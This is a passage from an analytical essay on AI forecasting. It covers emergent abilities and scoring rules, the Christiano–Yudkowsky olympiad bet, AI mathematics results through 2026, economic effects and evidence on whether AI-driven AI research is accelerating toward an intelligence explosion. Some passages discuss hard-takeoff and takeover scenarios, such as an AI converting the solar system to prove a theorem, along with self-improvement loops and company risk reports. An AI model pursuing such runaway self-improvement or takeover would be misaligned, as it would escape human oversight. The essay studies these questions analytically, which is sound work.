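| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises almost steadily, while the right column stays near zero for a long time, then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities on one large benchmark involved two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement was much smoother. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

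Their explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when graded with a continuous score.

All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the measure that matters. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that does 99 percent of a bank transfer correctly may be worse than useless. People who check only whole answers may be surprised by a change they could have seen coming by tracking accuracy on single digits. Schaeffer and colleagues give good reason to doubt that models suddenly acquire new abilities, but a model that improves smoothly can still have abrupt practical effects.

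### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high school students, has an all-or-nothing threshold of this kind, and Christiano and Yudkowsky chose it for their only clear bet. They made their predictions in November 2021. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

Christiano set out the terms of their bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They were betting on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the "hardest problem". He usually defined this as the sixth problem, but in some years as the third, depending on the subjects, because he thought machines could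 solve certain kinds of problem by brute calculation. A bronze or silver medal would not have surprised him, and he guessed the chance of one was about 20 percent.

They bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit by Christiano's count, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. An observer who had trusted them equally might trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano later accepted that even this could be too large an adjustment, since neither had thought about the question for long.

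He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. A gold would suggest to him that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than the slow growth of machine learning systems does. But he thought he would learn little from it about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because people had invested so little in proving theorems by machine. It also wouldn't test trend extrapolation, as there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

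Yudkowsky had his own complaint about the choice of subject. He had first named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run, but none of them could settle the matter soon.

At the 2024 International Math Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, although they took longer than the contest allows. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to explain how he would judge the result. Under his rules, a company could not run a hundred systems and report whichever did best, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He wrote that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also admitted that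 he had initially made a snap judgment that gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week just by looking at old problems and medal thresholds.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), each solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Both used general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered. The olympiad certified Google's result, and OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet, and Yudkowsky later cited it as one of the few clear tests of his views on the distance from village idiot to Einstein.

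Yudkowsky deserves the credit for the result, but the details favor him less. Neither system solved problem 6, so Christiano's more confident prediction was correct. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold in only some of the years, without solving the hardest problem, would change his mind less.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The models solved the five problems rated from 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and Google's specialized system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. In an ordinary year, with two hard problems, the same models might well have missed gold. Epoch AI considered reliability the real achievement,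 because each model could submit only one proof per problem and none of the five proofs had a gap.

So the gold medal was a threshold that models crossed after a series of smaller gains. Forecasters were surprised mainly by the date. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes one set of figures in which the median forecast for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano because he had been less sure than Christiano that gold was far away. But he needed only fast progress to win, whether it came smoothly or in a jump.

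OpenAI's Alexander Wei described such a curve, with models progressing from problems that take the best people about 0.1 minutes to problems that take 1 minute, then 10, then 100 for the olympiad. The mathematician David White observed that agents able to solve problems that take about an hour and a half were arriving "right on time" according to METR's trend.

### Mathematics in 2026

Few mathematicians thought the olympiad result brought the great open problems within reach. Daniel Litt wrote in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while one of his own papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal, he was no help to any research mathematician.

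A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had suggested a reason to expect the opposite. In some areas, research problems are easier than the hardest olympiad problems for anyone who knows enough earlier results and can combine them. Learning those results takes people years, but it is much less of an obstacle for a machine.

In 2026 the results came quickly:

- In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which had been open for 80 years.
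- In July, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100 percent on that year's olympiad problems, as AFP reported.
- In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.
- In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.
- On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

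*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the last of these. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers.

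Forecasters had not expected it. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters saw only a 10 percent chance that AI or humans would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Surprise alone doesn't show that AI broke its earlier trend, since people can fail to extend an existing trend. If the olympiad represents a 100-minute horizon in July 2025, doubling every seven months would give a horizon of about 8 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would give about 27 hours. Even if the Riemann hypothesis needed only one working year of 2,000 hours, which is surely far too little, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks to reach that level in sixteen months.

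By this measure, mathematics was far ahead of the trend, but the measure is poorly suited to famous problems. METR's horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, whereas a problem like the Riemann hypothesis needs to be solved only once. A laboratory can attempt thousands of problems, spend millions of dollars on one of them, and publish the successes. Because a computer can check a formal proof, failed attempts waste little except computing time. A system with a horizon of a day could therefore sometimes solve a problem that people had failed to solve for a century, particularly if they had missed a connection between distant fields.

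The sequence also looks more like rapid growth than a leap from nothing. AI won silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, then got a perfect score in 2026, and it settled lesser conjectures before greater ones. It also proved a weaker version of the final result first. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeta function's important zeros lie on one line, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that they stay a fixed distance away from the edge of a certain strip. AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by October, and human experts had already worked through that proof when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared, a month before Alpöge's announcement.

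Christiano's rule that worse versions come first therefore held, but the worse versions sometimes came only weeks earlier. He had explained the olympiad results and AlphaGo by saying that those fields were neglected, so a large laboratory could make rapid gains cheaply. That explanation is weaker for 2026, when several laboratories were competing to solve the same problems.

The competition is also evidence against one project pulling far ahead of the rest. Google and OpenAI reached gold in the same week. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival solution to Navier–Stokes when OpenAI released its own, and they announced a stronger one in November. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had also written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which others are still examining. If it holds up, mathematicians were closer to solving the problem without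 AI than was commonly believed.

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove the hypothesis. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

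The proof now exists, but the rest of Alexander's scenario has not happened. The best AI was already a formidable mathematician a month before the proof, and a month afterward it still could not build the ring he described. Williams notes that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. People chose the hypothesis as a warning sign because they assumed that a mind able to prove it could do nearly everything else. That assumption relies on the same single scale of intelligence as the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein.

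On that scale, though, AI's progress in mathematics fits Yudkowsky's drawing better than his concession suggests. OpenAI released o1, one of his candidates for the village idiot's level, in September 2024. If the Riemann hypothesis counts as Einstein's level, AI took about twenty-six months to get from one level to the other. That is far longer than he expected in 2008 but much shorter than most mathematicians expected in 2025.

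Some philosophers deny that this was a mathematical achievement. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics. A machine that can establish a truth nobody else could has gained a capability, whether or not people learn anything from its reasoning.

### Output, jobs and investment

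Christiano's economic forecast has done much worse than his forecast of smooth progress. World output grew by about 6 percent in 2021, as economies recovered from the pandemic, but growth has since returned to roughly its earlier rate of 3 percent a year. Doubling output in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year, and no year has reached the 10 percent that he thought the world would very likely see before any catastrophe.

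Employment has also changed little. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, HRD America reported. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, *Fortune*, December 2026), which is little more than a tenth of 1 percent of US jobs. Goldman also estimated that data centers had raised construction employment by 319,000 above its trend, so AI may so far have created more jobs in construction than companies say it has eliminated in offices.

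Investment fits Christiano's view better, since he had expected spending on AI research and development to grow from about $10 billion a year to trillions. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centers. That total includes far more than research, but it shows that companies are investing heavily in AI well before it can do most human work.

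Yudkowsky expected no boom before AI killed everyone, only growth of about 5 percent a year, and growth since 2021 has been even slower. He thought laws and bureaucracies would keep AI from changing the economy. Slow adoption would have the same effect even without regulation, and there is good evidence for it. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau figure reported in *Fortune*. The absence of a boom therefore supports his view but doesn't show that he was right about the cause.

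World output is also a late sign of a change in power. European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, but growth in world output became obvious only in the nineteenth century. Growth in the leading country is an earlier sign, since Britain's population was already growing about twice as fast as the world's between 1500 and 1700. An AI company or a government might likewise gain a great deal of influence before it showed in world output.

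The record on sudden emergence is therefore mixed. AI products have so far had limited effects on output and employment, much as that hypothesis predicts. But it also predicts narrow products, and since 2020 people have used a long series of general systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, which several companies built at about the same time. This is strong evidence against the "brain in a box", at least for the kind of AI that people have built so far. Someone who expects a different kind of learning algorithm, as Byrnes does, can still expect a jump when somebody finds it.

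The economic test remains open. Christiano predicted that AI would transform the economy before it could take over the world, not that every improvement in AI would show up in growth. If AI that powerful is decades away, ordinary growth in 2026 is what he would expect, but if it is two years away, little time remains for the transformation he predicted. Suppose world output grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two years. The sooner overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives, the less likely it is that economic growth will provide the years of warning Christiano predicted, even if every capability curve stays smooth.

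## Whether AI research by AI is producing an explosion

Explosive feedback is the main reason to think that overwhelmingly powerful AI might be only a year or two away. The capability trends since 2020 don't show whether this feedback is happening, because people did nearly all AI research for most of that time. By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the work for outsiders to look for an effect. The best evidence suggests that AI has sped up progress considerably at one leading company. An explosion also requires the pace to keep rising, and there is still little evidence of that.

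### How AI builds AI in 2026

A researcher at a leading company can now describe an experiment to a model, which writes the code, starts a small training run and reports the result. People decide which results to use in the next large training run. The model produced by that run replaces the old one as a research assistant, and the cycle repeats.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described a loop in which AI helps build AI to the *Financial Times* in November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems there help researchers design new models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is giving AI a growing share of its development work, but that no AI can yet design and build its own successor alone, and that it is not inevitable that one will.

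The loop differs from the seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined in almost every practical respect:

| | Seed AI | AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The program's own code | A successor model, which people train with AI's help |
| Who does the work | The program, once its programmers have made it good enough | Researchers and engineers, with AI doing more of the work each year |
| Hardware | Possibly modest at first, with more to rent or steal later | Large data centers, for experiments as well as training |
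| Length of a round | Possibly hours or less | Minutes for a change in code, but usually months for a new generation of models |
| Rivals | One project pulls far ahead | Several companies run similar loops |

This is closer to what Good described in 1965, since he wrote about machines designing other machines. It also makes the length of a round harder to define. Google released four variants of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, but variants can share much of their training, so these releases don't show that Google completed four rounds in five weeks.

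### The pace at Anthropic

METR made the most thorough outside study of the loop. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not test the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

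Part of the evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the tasks are assumed to be, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speedup look larger than it was.

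Even if progress did become twice as fast, something other than AI could be the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

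A doubling of the pace of AI progress doesn't by itself show that a feedback loop has started. Scores on Epoch AI's index started rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, when models could do very little AI research.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. In its public risk report in August, it had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but in the private version it called a larger factor plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said the models might already have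 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's employees perceive a much larger effect. In informal polls in October, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample and how the company framed the questions.

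Even if the employees are right about some of their tasks, the company could still be only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and AI makes coding 12 times as fast. A project that took 100 hours now takes about 54, so the researcher gets 1.85 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would get only twice as much done.

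METR has also tried a method that doesn't depend on people's impressions. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models to help. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models are more useful to researchers. But the task has a clear measure of success, and a laboratory needs many things besides a faster program to build a better model.

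### The pace at Google

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports the findings, which come from Google's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

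A month later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Both statements can be true. If each new gain requires 20 percent more research than the last, and AI supplies the extra 20 percent, then AI is a major factor because it keeps the pace steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. A chief executive also has commercial reasons to describe his company's methods as powerful, so the measured trend deserves more weight than the interview.

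The companies' results may differ because they measure progress differently, or because Anthropic has got more out of AI in its research. One company reports a steady trend and an evaluator reports a doubling at another, so we can't yet treat the doubling as typical of the industry.

### Which experiments to run

If AI only wrote code, people would still have to decide what to try, and that would soon hold up research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model makes some of those decisions. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt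 on each task as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard in less than half the computing time, an average advantage of 2.3 times. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks. This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But improvement in the final results did not accelerate. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final solutions, the models' scores relative to the experts' had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. If an expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours, and a new model reaches it after 10 but improves only slightly in the remaining 30, the model is four times as efficient, but its final solution is hardly better. An explosion requires AI to find improvements that people would not have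 found in the available time, so the slower trend is an important qualification.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a major component that was absent from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. Most of the experts and most of the better AI runs combined known methods, which was apparently enough for these tasks.

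Real research often has no reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring function from four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. The experts did not do this harder version, so it is unclear how they would have compared. Four tasks are also too few for a firm conclusion.

AI does less well in studies of more open-ended work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the attempt. The agents could do the engineering but not the research as a whole. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on early results from a new Epoch AI test.

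AI's ability to choose research problems is harder to test. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. Other researchers made the same choice about 77 percent of the time, and the model Fable 5 did so about 60 percent of the time; guessing would give 50 percent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but were much worse at matching their specific approaches. Both tests score a model on how well it agrees with people, so a model with better ideas than theirs could get a low score.

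*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) proposes tracking automation across all the work of an AI company, not just the parts that are easiest to measure. It divides this work into more than sixty tasks, from monitoring training runs to keeping computers working, and rates how far AI has automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to start an explosion. AI might also make some tasks unnecessary, since AIs that can share their results directly may not need to write memos for one another.

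### Returns to research and the supply of experiments

Whether the loop explodes depends largely on how much more efficient AI software becomes when research effort doubles. Once AI has fully replaced human researchers, and if the number of chips stays fixed, the loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles.

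Economists express this as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. This number equals λ/β in the growth equation that Ord discusses, and the threshold for an explosion is 1. At 1.2, doubling the effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient, compared with 1.7 times at 0.8.

Both values are realistic. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then at Epoch AI, estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Their estimates for several other kinds of software were higher but less certain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They guessed that once AI could do all AI research, there was about a 60 percent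 chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, but only about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

These estimates range widely on both sides of the threshold, so they can't settle whether an explosion will happen. They also come from periods when people did the research, and returns may change once AI does it.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the loop even if returns are high. If AI gives a laboratory a hundred times as much thinking but no more chips, the laboratory may have thousands of ideas it can't test. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on spending and staff at four AI companies. In one version of their model, computing power and researchers could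 easily replace each other, but when they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two could hardly replace each other at all.

TasteVal provides some newer evidence. A model that chooses experiments twice as well gets as much from one chip as another model gets from running the same chip for twice as long, so better judgment can partly make up for a shortage of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with computing time, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

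They then asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. A model that could do this perfectly would not need to run the experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030. That is useful progress, but it doesn't suggest that AI will be able to do without experiments in 2027.

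All of these experiments fit on one chip. Some facts about large models may appear only when somebody trains one, and in those cases good judgment on small experiments will help less. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but the loop could still run out of experiments after that.

### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figures give about the same number, since METR attributed 80 percent of a twofold acceleration to AI, and 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that this is a much bigger effect than making employees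 1.7 times as productive, since faster employees still have to wait for experiments.

All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had changed their forecasts only slightly. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

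Most of their methods give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, but this agreement is less impressive than it looks. They got the earliest date by taking their existing model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance. When a measurement is both surprising and imprecise, error probably explains some of the surprise, and a forecast that treats 1.7 as exact doesn't account for that.

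The forecast also depends heavily on how recent the speed-up is. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May. The gain over the pace without AI would then have grown from 20% to 70% in six months, and the same proportional growth would make progress almost ten times as fast by November 2027. If AI was already making progress 1.5 times as fast in May, the same calculation makes it only 2.4 times as fast by November 2027. METR's estimates are too rough to distinguish between these cases.

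The group says that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that AI was improving on the scenario's other measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. So AI seems to be contributing to research earlier than they expected, though the results of that research arrived later.

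Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil put his median date at 2040 and gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil set out much of his reasoning in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Algorithms have improved while computing power was growing enormously, so he doubted that their past progress showed how fast they would improve on a fixed supply of chips. He also argued that AI still lacked abilities people take for granted, such as keeping a long project on course, and would need far more computing power to acquire them. That argument has weakened, since the agents in TasteVal managed research projects lasting up to five days. His first argument is still strong, because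 nobody has yet observed rapid software progress without growing hardware.

The disagreement is smaller than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. Erdil gives a 20 percent chance to an explosion within about two years, and the most cautious of the AI Futures forecasters gives a 35 percent chance to top-expert AI within about one year. They mainly disagree about how much to infer from a recent acceleration. If AI's contribution at Anthropic rises clearly through 2027 while the company's supply of chips grows at the usual rate, Erdil's position will become hard to defend. If the pace stays near twice the old rate, the AI Futures Project will have mistaken a one-time gain for the start of an explosion.

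### What an explosion would prove about the early argument

An explosion in 2027 would support Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would leave people far behind. It would also support Yudkowsky's view that the returns on cognitive reinvestment are high. Hanson's skepticism about a local takeoff would seem less plausible if one company pulled far ahead of the others, but not if several accelerated together.

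Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected explosive feedback, so an explosion from AI doing AI research would not favor Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. Christiano had predicted that AI would make research about twice as productive before it could do the research alone, and METR's findings at Anthropic look much like that stage. An explosion now would show that Yudkowsky was right about what follows a smooth climb toward human ability, though in 2008 he thought such a climb unlikely.

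An explosion also would not show that idealized agents were a good guide, since the models doing the research are not close to ideal reasoners. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just luck, while the best human experts measured the random variation at the start.

The supply of experiments is a better test of whether the idealized-agent abstraction misled early writers. If waiting for chips and training runs slows AI research by AI for decades, the early argument will have left out the most important factor. The omission will have done little harm to the forecast if AI chooses experiments so well that a chip shortage hardly slows it, but the early writers could not have known that in 2008.
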